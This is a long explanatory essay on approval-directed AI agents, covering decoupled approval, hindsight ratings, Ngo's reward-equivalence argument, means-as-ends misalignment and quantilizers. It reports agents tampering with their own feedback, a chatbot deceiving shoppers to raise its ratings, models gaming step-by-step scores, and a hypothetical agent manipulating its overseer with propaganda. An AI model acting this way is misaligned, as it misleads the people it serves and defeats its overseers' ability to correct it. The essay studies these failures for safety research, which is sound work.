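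This guarantee is about typical behavior and may not cover very rare errors. If the same system makes a disastrous choice once in a million decisions, it makes about one a day. Hugh reviews one decision in 100,000, so he would see such a choice about once every 270 years.

Random selection doesn't by itself stop an action from affecting its own rating. If Arthur alters the rating form and Hugh reviews the decision a week later, Hugh enters his rating on the altered form. In a version that Christiano published in 2016, the system usually takes its chosen action but occasionally submits a description of it to a human operator instead. The system doesn't carry out the action in those cases, so the action's effects can't influence the operator's score, though the description can still mislead the operator.

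### Rating one action and taking another

Uesato and colleagues' "decoupled approval" lets the agent keep acting at every step while collecting ratings. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy (the probability it gives each action in a given situation). It carries out one action, a, asks the supervisor about the other, k, and learns only from that answer.

In the policy-gradient version, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, each update is

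θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

where α is the size of the step, π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in situation s, and d is the rating the agent receives. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely, so a high rating for k raises its probability.

Uesato and colleagues write a possibly corrupt rating as d = δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the supervisor's true approval of the rated action k in state s, and c is an error caused by the current state of the world. The executed action a can affect c, but k can't, because the agent drew it separately. The error's average contribution to the update is therefore the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. So on average, the update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted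 ratings.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If each rating is for the action the agent just took, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Under decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Working keeps its correct lead of 1 even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

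The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, regardless of which action the question is about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandizing, raise only the ratings for questions about themselves. Suppose working is rated 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating when the question is about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, the average rating for tampering is 5, so the agent learns to tamper. If it tampers only 5% of the time, that average is 0.5, so it learns to work.

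Christiano's hacking case has the same structure. An influence that raises all ratings equally doesn't affect the choice, but one that raises the rating of the action that causes it can take over if the agent is already likely enough to choose that action. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee might still hold if such actions start out rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. They also assume that the supervisor's approval accurately reflects long-term consequences, and that the agent does not generalize from one situation to another.

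The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. An agent could collect apples as intended or push the blocks to change the recorded feedback. A program trained on the true rewards supplied the approval ratings. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

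| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
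| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from having the agent maximize approval one step at a time. These agents threw blocks they came across while collecting apples, but they didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and the policy-gradient version matched the agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

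The experiment gives little evidence about persuasion, since the program that gave the ratings could not be flattered or misled. Its actions were also small physical movements, whereas Uesato and colleagues expect real approval to cover larger actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, and a single instruction could start a long sequence that includes tampering. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to forecast the results of actions that the agent never takes.

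### Forecasts and results

Forecasts are a weak basis for approval when the agent controls what the overseer believes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings. A person who rates shopping advice at the end of a conversation has not yet received the product, so the rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot has just shaped.

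The foresight value of a choice is the person's expected utility according to what the person believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is the expected utility according to a separate model of the world, which need not rely on the chatbot's claims. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of those on offer has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the chatbot lies and leaves the customer 95% sure that one set qualifies, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. The honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so the lie scores higher when ratings use foresight value.

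Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants. Each assistant could see a table of three products' features, but the customer could not. A larger model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and rated the service straight away or after seeing a simulated result. The true-utility score followed the scheme above, except that a suitable purchase scored less than 1 if a cheaper suitable product was available. Satisfaction ran from −1 to 1. For one model, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. When it was trained instead on ratings given after the simulated result, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

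They then recruited 200 people online to shop with assistants trained each way. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the service again, and could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
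| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so people could not tell from the conversation which assistant was misleading them.

This is strong evidence against forecasts by an overseer who knows less than the agent, but weaker evidence against the forecasts Christiano had in mind, because his overseer, Hugh, is supposed to know everything the agent, Arthur, knows. A rater who could see the product table would have marked down the false claim about 8K without waiting for the television to arrive.

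Rating actions in hindsight gives the agent a reason to arrange what the overseer will see. In Christiano's example, an AI protects its user from attack and gets a high reward whenever the user appears not to have been attacked, so disabling the alarms earns the same reward as stopping the attackers. An overseer who rates only forecasts would reject the plan to disable the alarms before anything happened, provided they understood it. Hindsight also makes the agent more outcome-directed. If Hugh rates the pink car after seeing it, the agent has reason to repeat the standby booking at a second body shop unless he marks it down.

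Liang and colleagues partly avoid this by simulating the results. Their simulator can ignore the chatbot's words, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them, even if the simulator makes mistakes. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own smaller model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the simulator can ignore the chatbot's words because they affect the world only through the customer's decision, whereas an agent that disables alarms acts on the world directly. A simulator has to take that action into account to predict what happens next, and if it then shows Hugh only what his alarms would report, he will see no sign of a problem.

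Researchers have since ranked methods of approval by how much they depend on outcomes, and approval based on outcomes failed in one test. Basing approval on forecasts instead does not completely remove that dependence. Christiano pointed out that an overseer often expects an action to work because similar actions have worked before, and that the agent would be much less useful if the overseer refused to reason this way. If an earlier security measure silenced the alarms and Hugh recorded it as a success, he may approve the next one in advance.

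## Whether ratings of single steps contain a goal

Hugh may rate a step highly because he likes the step itself or because of what he expects it to lead to. On a long errand, his expectations will usually matter more. For example, most people would approve of driving to a body shop only because they expect it to get the car repaired. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that ratings like these already contain a goal. His argument applies to any set of ratings, so if he is right, an approval-directed agent may just be an outcome-directed agent described differently.

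### Reading a reward off the ratings

Ngo compares Arthur with a reinforcement learning agent, which receives a numerical reward after each step and tries to maximize its total reward over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the agent by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. If γ is 0, the agent values only its next reward. Knox and Stone (2014) call such an agent fully myopic in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

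The optimal action-value function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then acts as well as possible. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q collects the most reward. If s′ is the situation that follows and a′ stands for the actions available there, then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The value of a step is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best step after it. (If chance affects what follows, Q is the average over the possibilities.) Ngo put Hugh's rating M in place of Q and solved for the reward:

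R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Whatever ratings Hugh gives, they are the optimal action-value function of this reward. So if Arthur takes the top-rated action at every step, it behaves exactly like an agent that plans far ahead to maximize R.

In the pink car example, γ = 0.9. The car is at home in situation A and at the body shop in situation B, and the errand ends when the car is pink. In each situation, Arthur can "go", which moves the errand forward, or "stay". The ratings here go above 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

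| Step | Hugh's rating | Best rating available next | Reward from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Stay at A | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| Go from B to the pink car | 10 | none | 10 |
| Stay at B | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |

Arthur compares 9 with 8.1 and takes the car to the shop, then compares 10 with 9 and has it painted. Arthur never calculates the chance of a pink car, but Hugh's ratings are the same numbers a planner would calculate if a pink car were worth 10 and nothing else mattered.

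Ngo concluded that rating actions in advance doesn't by itself prevent dangerous long-term behavior. The same behavior scores best for an agent that learns from the reward R and for one that learns one step at a time from ratings equal to Q. Learning one step at a time doesn't settle whether the second agent also thinks only one step ahead.

*IQ-Learn* (2021), a machine learning method for imitating an expert, relies on a closely related proof that, for a fixed policy, rewards correspond one to one with action values of a slightly randomized kind. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a similar correspondence for language models, where each action adds a piece of text, so the model can never return to an earlier situation. The mathematics is sound, but people disagree about what it implies.

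### Is it always a goal?

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, objected that the formula proves too much, because it produces a reward from any table of numbers, including a meaningless one. Suppose Arthur gives each action a random score when first considering it, and always takes the highest-scoring action. The formula still gives a reward that Arthur maximizes, but nobody would expect Arthur to gather money or resist being switched off. Turner pointed out that the best behavior for most reward functions involves seeking power. Most patterns of behavior don't, even though each one is best for some reward function.

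The recovered reward also depends on features of the ratings that don't affect what Arthur does. If Hugh adds 5 to both ratings at the body shop, Arthur still has the car painted, but the formula now gives a reward of −4.5 for taking the car to the shop, 0.5 for each step of waiting there and 15 for painting it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in IQ-Learn, which can fit an expert's choices without identifying a unique reward, unless something else fixes the baseline in each situation.

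One way to distinguish a real goal from a reward that only redescribes behavior is to ask how simple the reward is. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a project that Ngo mentored, starts from the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward. It counts a policy as more coherent if optimizing a randomly drawn reward function is more likely to produce it than choosing actions at random is. One version favors sparse reward functions, which are zero almost everywhere. In small simulated worlds with ten situations and four actions in each, the best clue to how a policy had arisen was the number of situations in which the agent stayed put. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) extends the idea by treating a policy as goal-directed if it does well on many reward functions, since this suggests that it could adapt to new circumstances.

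By this standard, Hugh's ratings of the car errand do contain a goal. The recovered reward is 10 for a pink car and 0 for everything else, which is about as sparse as a reward can be. Ngo's argument works best for an overseer who, like Hugh, rates each step by how much it helps bring about one result.

Ratings can also contain preferences that no goal about results would express. Turner noted that the equivalence fails if the reward can depend only on the situation an action leads to. Suppose Arthur can get the same appointment by asking politely or by inventing an emergency, and the situation afterwards is identical. Hugh might rate the polite request 8 and the lie 2. The formula can reproduce this preference, but only by attaching different rewards to the two methods. An agent that valued only the resulting situation would be indifferent between them. One way Hugh's ratings could make Arthur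 mild is that Hugh can mark down an excessive method even when it gets the same result.

### A mistake that adding up makes worse

Arthur can now also enter a side room, X, from A. The room contains Hugh's rating form, and altering the form ends the errand. Altering it has a mistaken rating of 200. The step into X has a rating of 1, because Hugh sees no reason for Arthur to go there.

At A, taking the car to the shop is rated 9 and entering X is rated 1, so Arthur takes the car to the shop and never reaches the action with the mistaken rating. An agent that treats ratings as rewards and adds them up makes the detour, because entering X and altering the form gets it 1 + 0.9 × 200 = 181, more than it can get any other way.

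Ngo's equivalence still holds. The formula gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 200 = −179 for entering X. A planner with this reward values the detour at −179 + 180 = 1 and stays away, like Arthur. But nobody would write a reward of −179 for walking into a room. Anyone who knew enough to write it would know about the mistaken 200 and could correct that. A designer who overlooked the mistake would presumably give entering X a reward of 0, and a planner would then value the detour at 180.

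So although every approval function has an equivalent reward function, an ordinary mistake in one is equivalent to a very strange mistake in the other. For each step mistakenly rated high, the equivalent reward function must have a penalty of exactly the right size on every route to that step.

Ngo accepted part of this. He expected an agent that learned from total reward to seek out situations where it could raise its own feedback, but he did not expect an agent that learned one step at a time to do so systematically. The agents that Uesato and colleagues trained one step at a time behaved roughly this way, moving the blocks only when they came across them. Ngo thought the difference would matter little in practice. He argued that an agent trained with basic precautions is unlikely to discover tampering by accident, so one that does tamper probably already had goals that led it to.

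The protection also depends on where the mistake is. If the only route to the body shop went through X, Arthur would reach X on the way, find that altering the form had the highest rating there, and alter it.

### Treating means as ends

Adding up ratings can cause trouble even if every rating is correct. In the original example, Hugh rates waiting at the body shop 9, because Arthur can still have the car painted on the next step. An agent that adds up ratings gets 10 for having the car painted, which ends the errand. If it waits forever, with each later rating discounted by 10%, it gets 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. The agent therefore never has the car painted, because it gets credit at every step for still being able to do so on the next.

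Knox and Stone saw this in experiments with human trainers. People tend to give more positive than negative feedback, so an agent that adds it up may keep going around a loop, which they call a "positive circuit", instead of reaching a goal that ends the feedback. Earlier systems had discounted human feedback unusually heavily, often with γ between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone argued that this was justified. For tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, they recommended learning only from immediate feedback. Taking later feedback into account worked much better when the task continued past the goal.

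Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage a small version of this error can do. Their example has three situations:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The agent can try to leave, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability, ε.
- At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on.
- At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number, L. The agent then returns to the common state.

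Suppose L is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. The best policy is to keep moving, since a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of 50, a twentieth of L, because it leads to the terminal goal. The agent then gets about 10.3 per step if it keeps moving and 50 per step if it stays at the instrumental goal forever, so it stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

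Marklund and colleagues describe the error as mixing reward with value, where the value of a situation includes the rewards that may follow it. Up to a change of scale, the mistaken reward is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of mixing. They prove that, for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck in this way if L is large enough and ε is small enough.

People's judgments naturally produce such a mixture. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. A person comparing two short paths that both stop before the treasure would probably choose the one that gets closer. The usual method of learning from such choices assumes that the person compares only the rewards along each path, so it infers that squares near the treasure are rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps in this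 way, the method can learn the value function as if it were the reward. The agent in the three-situation example then gets stuck even if L is only slightly more than 1, provided ε is small.

Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in environments where the agent can rarely return to the most rewarding situations but can often return to ones that are valuable only for what they lead to. The car errand fits because a pink car ends it, while Arthur can wait at the body shop indefinitely. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* also fits. A player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent that learned its rewards from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, because it gets credit for each success and a cured patient would leave. Another hypothetical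 system gets credit for steps toward shutting down, so it keeps running to take more of them.

The theorems concern a very simple world, and the therapist and shutdown cases are hypothetical, but the game shows that the failure can happen with learned rewards. The game is evidence for Ngo's claim that human judgments of steps contain a goal, and also for following those judgments one step at a time. In the three-situation example, the terminal goal has a higher value than the instrumental goal, so an agent that compared only the values of the situations it could reach next would move on to the terminal goal. The harm comes from counting the future again in judgments that already include it.

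### The same problem in language models

Some developers train language models to solve mathematical problems by having a second model score each step of a solution. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up these scores caused training to collapse almost at once. In one example, the model wrote three steps about how to approach a problem and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The introductory steps had high scores, so training on the total made the model more likely to write them and less likely to write the incorrect solution steps. The model was learning to talk about the problem without solving it.

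Cheng and colleagues instead judged a solution by its worst remaining step, so adding high-scoring steps could not raise the solution's score. Models trained this way reasoned about as well as models trained on whether their final answers were correct, with only 30% as many training steps. Basing a tenth of the training on correct final answers reduced the remaining exploitation.

A model can still choose what counts as a step when the scores are combined differently. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models rewarded for the average score of their steps split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the proportion of correct steps. Under another scoring rule, models put the whole solution into a single step to get a perfect score. Taking the top-rated action at every step would keep Arthur from being rewarded for the number of steps, but it wouldn't give Hugh a fixed unit to rate. Issa Rice's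 point that the safeguard depends on what counts as a single action applies here too.

### Rating against the best available step

Hugh could make his ratings safer to add up by rating each step against the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies ratings of this kind, which it calls the optimal advantage. The advantage of action a in situation s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of that action and V(s) is the value of the best action. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

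In the car errand, going forward then has a rating of 0 in both situations. Waiting at the body shop has a rating of 9 − 10 = −1, so an agent no longer gains by waiting forever. Entering X has a rating of 1 − 9 = −8. Altering the form is still the top-rated action inside X, but its rating is now 0, which doesn't make up for the −8 for entering. An agent that adds up these ratings takes the car to the shop and has it painted, as Arthur does. Knox and colleagues prove that, in general, if the top rating in every situation is 0, an agent that adds up ratings and an agent that takes the top-rated action behave in the same way, whatever the discount factor.

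Small rating errors can bring the problem back when an agent can repeat an action indefinitely. Suppose Hugh is slightly too generous at the body shop, rating painting the car 0.3 and waiting 0.1. Arthur still has the car painted. With γ = 0.9, the other agent gets 0.3 for painting the car but 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 for waiting forever, so it waits. Knox and colleagues therefore consider it simpler and better to take the top-rated action directly. They note that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT had in effect been doing this across replies, by training each reply on its own score and ignoring later scores.

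This supports a limited version of Christiano's proposal. If Hugh's ratings already reflect what each step leads to, Arthur gains nothing by adding them up, and doing so exposes it to mistakes it would otherwise never encounter. But Hugh still has to produce such ratings, and Ngo and his critics mostly disagreed about whether Hugh could.

### Can Hugh foresee enough without being manipulated?

Ngo thought giving ratings in advance put the overseer at a serious disadvantage. AlphaGo's developers only had to recognize who had won a game of Go to train the program with an ordinary reward. If they had trained it by rating moves in advance, they would have had to understand the merits of moves no human player would have thought of, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. The overseer needs to be considerably more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from AI.

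Ngo then argued that an overseer with enough foresight to train a useful agent also has enough to be manipulated. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and plans a good novel that also contains pro-AI propaganda. Hugh, the overseer, rates the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If his prediction is detailed enough, he reads the propaganda in it, finds it persuasive and rates the first paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces the plan to manipulate him, even though no single paragraph could have manipulated him.

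Hugh might try to predict that the book will contain propaganda without predicting the propaganda itself. Ngo replied that Hugh would not know whether the propaganda helped the book sell, so he would have to examine it. If he could not predict the book in that much detail, he could not reward plans that depend on such details, as useful plans often do. To rate the manufacture of a particular rocket bolt, for example, Hugh may have to foresee months in advance how it will fit with the other parts. Ngo thought engineering generally depends on precise details even more than persuasion does, in which case predictions too vague to convey propaganda would also be too vague for Hugh to rate the steps in building a rocket.

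The rocket is the weaker of Ngo's examples. Hugh can use a simulation to check that a bolt will hold without reading anything the agent might write to persuade him, just as Liang and colleagues' simulator did not have to rely on the chatbot's claims. It is much harder to check the novel this way, because the words that might manipulate Hugh are also the product he has to judge. So Ngo's dilemma holds for advice, arguments and other work that achieves its purpose by changing people's minds, but it is less convincing where someone can check the result by other means.

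Rohin Shah agreed with Ngo that it is harder to give approval than to recognize a good result, and that perfect approval could be converted into a perfect reward. Shah argued for approval because people make mistakes, and small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, whereas small errors in approval probably won't. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which designers wanted an agent to finish laps quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The agent drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the turns that kept it circling.

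Shah conceded that a person giving out rewards by hand might also have prevented this, but argued that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards. Ngo disagreed because he thought that people naturally judge results, and that an overseer who wanted an agent to find new strategies would have to predict and evaluate the results of each action. Shah answered that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people don't calculate the consequences before rejecting the idea of killing one person to give their organs to five others.

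Much of this disagreement depends on the task. A spectator can see that a boat is going in circles, and Hugh can see that a guard on the garage is excessive, without forecasting far ahead. But if Arthur proposed unfamiliar moves in Go and Hugh judged them by habit, Hugh would reject good moves along with bad ones. Ngo had tasks like this in mind when he argued that harmless approval functions are of little use if they can't teach an agent to do what people need.

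### Do the mistakes have to line up?

Turner compared two agents meant to give him a fun day. The first maximizes an imperfectly defined reward for "Turner has a fun day". He expected it to take over the world without giving him much fun. The second takes whatever actions he would approve of as likely to lead to a fun adventure. It could seize power only if he would approve of every step along the way. He described these approvals as "quasi-independently predicted" judgments, which would all have to combine into a dangerous policy. He thought this was possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

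Ngo replied that the judgments aren't close to independent, because Turner judges every step by whether it will lead to a fun adventure. If more money or influence makes the adventure more likely, the overseer has reason to approve of every step that gains some. Ngo gave the simpler example of an overseer who approves of actions that lead to collecting more berries. The agent learns to acquire whatever helps it collect berries, just as it would if it received a reward for each berry.

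Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove if it saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries. Ngo countered that a reward function could also penalize unauthorized attempts to gain power, if the overseer was equally able to notice them. Turner suspected this was the crux of the disagreement. Ngo is right that equally good information could support either kind of feedback, but the two agents respond differently when the overseer misses something. An agent that plans for reward can look for a route that the overseer fails to penalize at any step, whereas Arthur takes a route only if each step has the highest rating when Arthur reaches it.

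This gives less protection if the mistakes share a cause. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten steps, and Hugh has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving each one the top rating. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that he makes all ten is about 1 in 10 trillion. If they all follow from one false belief that he has a 5% chance of holding, the chance is 1 in 20.

Abram Demski, who also took part in the discussion, distinguished two kinds of error in a hypothetical overseer made up of many people, each of whom can pass parts of a question on to others. If each answer contains its own random error, an agent that imitates the overseer should be fairly safe. But if a wrong conclusion about human values spreads through all the answers that rely on it, Demski thought one-step training would be no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning in this respect. He suggested that a useful definition of myopic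 training should identify methods in which small errors are unlikely to have huge effects, though he did not know how to write one.

If Hugh rates each step by looking ahead to the best-rated step after it, a mistaken rating can spread to earlier steps. He originally gave entering the side room X a rating of 1, because he saw no reason to go there, and Arthur stayed out. When he looks ahead, he sees the mistaken 200 inside X, discounts it once and rates entering X 0.9 × 200 = 180. Arthur now goes in, even though it still looks only at the next rating, because Hugh's rating already takes the later step into account.

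Ngo made the same objection to letting the overseer watch a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. If the sequence manipulates the overseer into admiring the final situation, every action that led there gets a higher rating. Shah agreed that if a certain number of actions might be enough to manipulate the overseer, the overseer shouldn't wait for that many before giving a rating. Hindsight ratings are therefore especially likely to spread a mistaken judgment, but a forecast that relies on the same judgment can spread it too.

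Shah's claim about small errors therefore holds for errors that don't spread to other steps, but it fails when one mistaken belief affects how Hugh rates the whole path. This could easily happen on an errand where he judges every step by the same result. Turner's argument works only if Hugh bases some of his judgments on something other than the result he expects. If he dislikes Arthur going into the room with the rating form, regardless of what he expects to come of it, the 200 inside has no effect on that rating and Arthur stays out. Hugh can likewise give a second booking for the pink car a low rating, even though it makes success slightly more likely. But Arthur will also pass up an unusual step that would have helped, unless Hugh is willing to trust a forecast.

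## How selection adds up over many steps and whether it can be capped

Suppose Arthur now thinks of ten things an ordinary person might do next at each step and takes the one Hugh would rate highest, instead of searching every possible action. One choice looks mild, since a person might have done the same thing anyway. But a long errand takes hundreds of choices, so how mild Arthur is overall depends on how they combine.

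### Measuring selection in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization in bits. It ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent got. The optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share. A one-in-eight result takes 3 bits, and a one-in-a-million result about 20.

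The share depends on a reference distribution, which gives how likely each outcome would be if nobody were optimizing. A polite email to a body shop is astronomically unlikely to come from random typing, but it is ordinary for people who want a car painted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the reference to be what would happen if the agent did nothing or took a default action. For Arthur, a sensible reference is what a person would do on the same errand, because the worry is that Arthur will depart from familiar behavior.

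Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the measure doesn't account for how many attempts the agent made. It measures how unusual the result is, which suits the question about mildness because an agent that reaches a drastic result with little effort is still not mild.

The cost of choosing the best of k actions follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of ordinary actions that Hugh rates no higher than a given action. For one action drawn at random, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of k draws falls below u only if all k do, which has probability uᵏ. Arthur is therefore k·uᵏ⁻¹ times as likely as a person to choose an action at level u. The average logarithm of this ratio over Arthur's choices, known as the KL divergence, is

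∫₀¹ k·uᵏ⁻¹ · ln(k·uᵏ⁻¹) du = ln k − (k − 1)/k

For k = 10, the result is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, or about 2 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper limit, because several draws may turn out to be the same action. Researchers had often treated it as exact. If a person has two equally likely options, choosing the better one adds at most 1 bit of optimization, however many draws Arthur makes. The amount also varies under Christiano's original rule, which always takes the top-rated action. The choice adds 2 bits if a person would have taken that action a quarter of the time, and about 30 bits if a person would have taken it once in a billion times.

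Selection, measured in bits, adds up over steps because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. A hundred best-of-ten choices therefore add up to about 200 bits. A typical sequence of Arthur's steps is then around 10⁶¹ times as likely to come from Arthur as from a person acting unaided.

Some language models already choose their output this way. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a system that drafts several versions of the next block of text, keeps the one with the highest predicted score and continues from there. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives results for a similar system that used blocks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Increasing the number of drafts per block from 2 to 16 raised the upper limit on total divergence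 from 2.9 to 27.7 nats (about 40 bits). These limits match the best-of-k formula for about 15 choices per reply. The system's lowest score across its objectives rose from 0.68 to 1.27. The last doubling, from 8 drafts to 16, added 9.6 nats to the limit but only 0.14 to the score.

### Why narrowing is not yet steering

Two hundred bits measure how unusual Arthur's sequence of steps is. They don't show that the steps lead anywhere in particular.

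Suppose Hugh's company has 100 cars to repaint. For each car, Arthur chooses between two body shops, Ash and Birch, and a person would be equally likely to pick either. Arthur always picks the one Hugh rates higher. This amounts to 1 bit of selection per car and 100 bits in total, whatever Hugh's ratings are based on.

If Hugh prefers whichever shop is closer to the car that day, about half the cars go to each. Ash will usually get between 40 and 60 of the 100 cars, as it would if the choices were random. Measured by how many cars Ash gets, this result takes only about 1 bit of selection. If Hugh instead wants to drive Birch out of business and rates every choice by whether it helps, all 100 cars go to Ash. Random choices would produce this once in 2¹⁰⁰ times, so all 100 bits have gone into one outcome.

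Ratings can also fall between these extremes. If Hugh's plan decides 60 of the choices and distance decides the other 40, Ash gets about 80 cars. Ash would get at least 80 by chance about once in 1.8 billion tries, so this result takes about 31 bits of selection.

The total over all the steps is therefore a ceiling on how strongly Arthur steers toward any one result. Arthur gets close to that ceiling only if the ratings favor the same result. This can happen without Hugh planning it. If Ash writes more persuasive quotes, the same bias in every rating sends the cars to Ash as reliably as a plan would. On a long errand, the ratings usually do favor the same result, because Hugh judges each step by what he expects it to lead to.

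### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 to limit selection directly. It ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the reference, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm grows by at most that factor. This holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary actions would be a disaster. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses a disaster at most one time in 1,000, even if all the disasters have excellent ratings, while a maximizer might choose one every time. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research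 Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, adds that no other strategy that keeps harm this low does better.

Arbital describes a quantilizer as an agent that expects an adversary who can make some outcomes terrible, as long as they were unlikely enough to begin with. The adversary would spoil any single excellent outcome the agent aimed at, so the agent spreads its choices over many good ones. This also gives it a reason not to build a maximizer, which would narrow the outcomes too far.

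Limiting how much each action's probability can grow is stricter than limiting the average number of bits. An agent limited to an average of 1 bit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to more than 6%, because it can use nearly all of that bit on the one action. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 also uses 1 bit, but it can raise the probability to at most two in a million. Best-of-ten can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of ten, because an action can win only if Arthur draws it.

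The guarantee about Hugh's true preferences depends on what kind of mistakes he makes. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats an action's true value as its score plus a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive, scores may be too generous but never too harsh. In that case, if human demonstrations lose at most k on average through the hidden part, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. If scores can also be far too harsh, the guarantee disappears, because hidden successes in the demonstrations may have offset hidden failures, and the quantilizer may keep the failures and discard the successes. Only straightforward imitation then has a guarantee.

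Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot got points for leaning forward, although its real task was to travel without falling. The quantilizers were trained to copy the top-scoring fraction of recorded human games. Agents trained to maximize the flawed score exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only one where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers selected whole games rather than single moves, so the experiments did not test repeated selection.

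### How the guarantee weakens over a sequence

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose some harm requires ten steps, and a person would take each one time in ten. A person would then take all ten once in 10 billion attempts. If each step makes up the whole top tenth of its distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer takes all ten with certainty. It stays within its limit of making each step at most 10 times as likely, but it makes the full sequence 10 billion times as likely.

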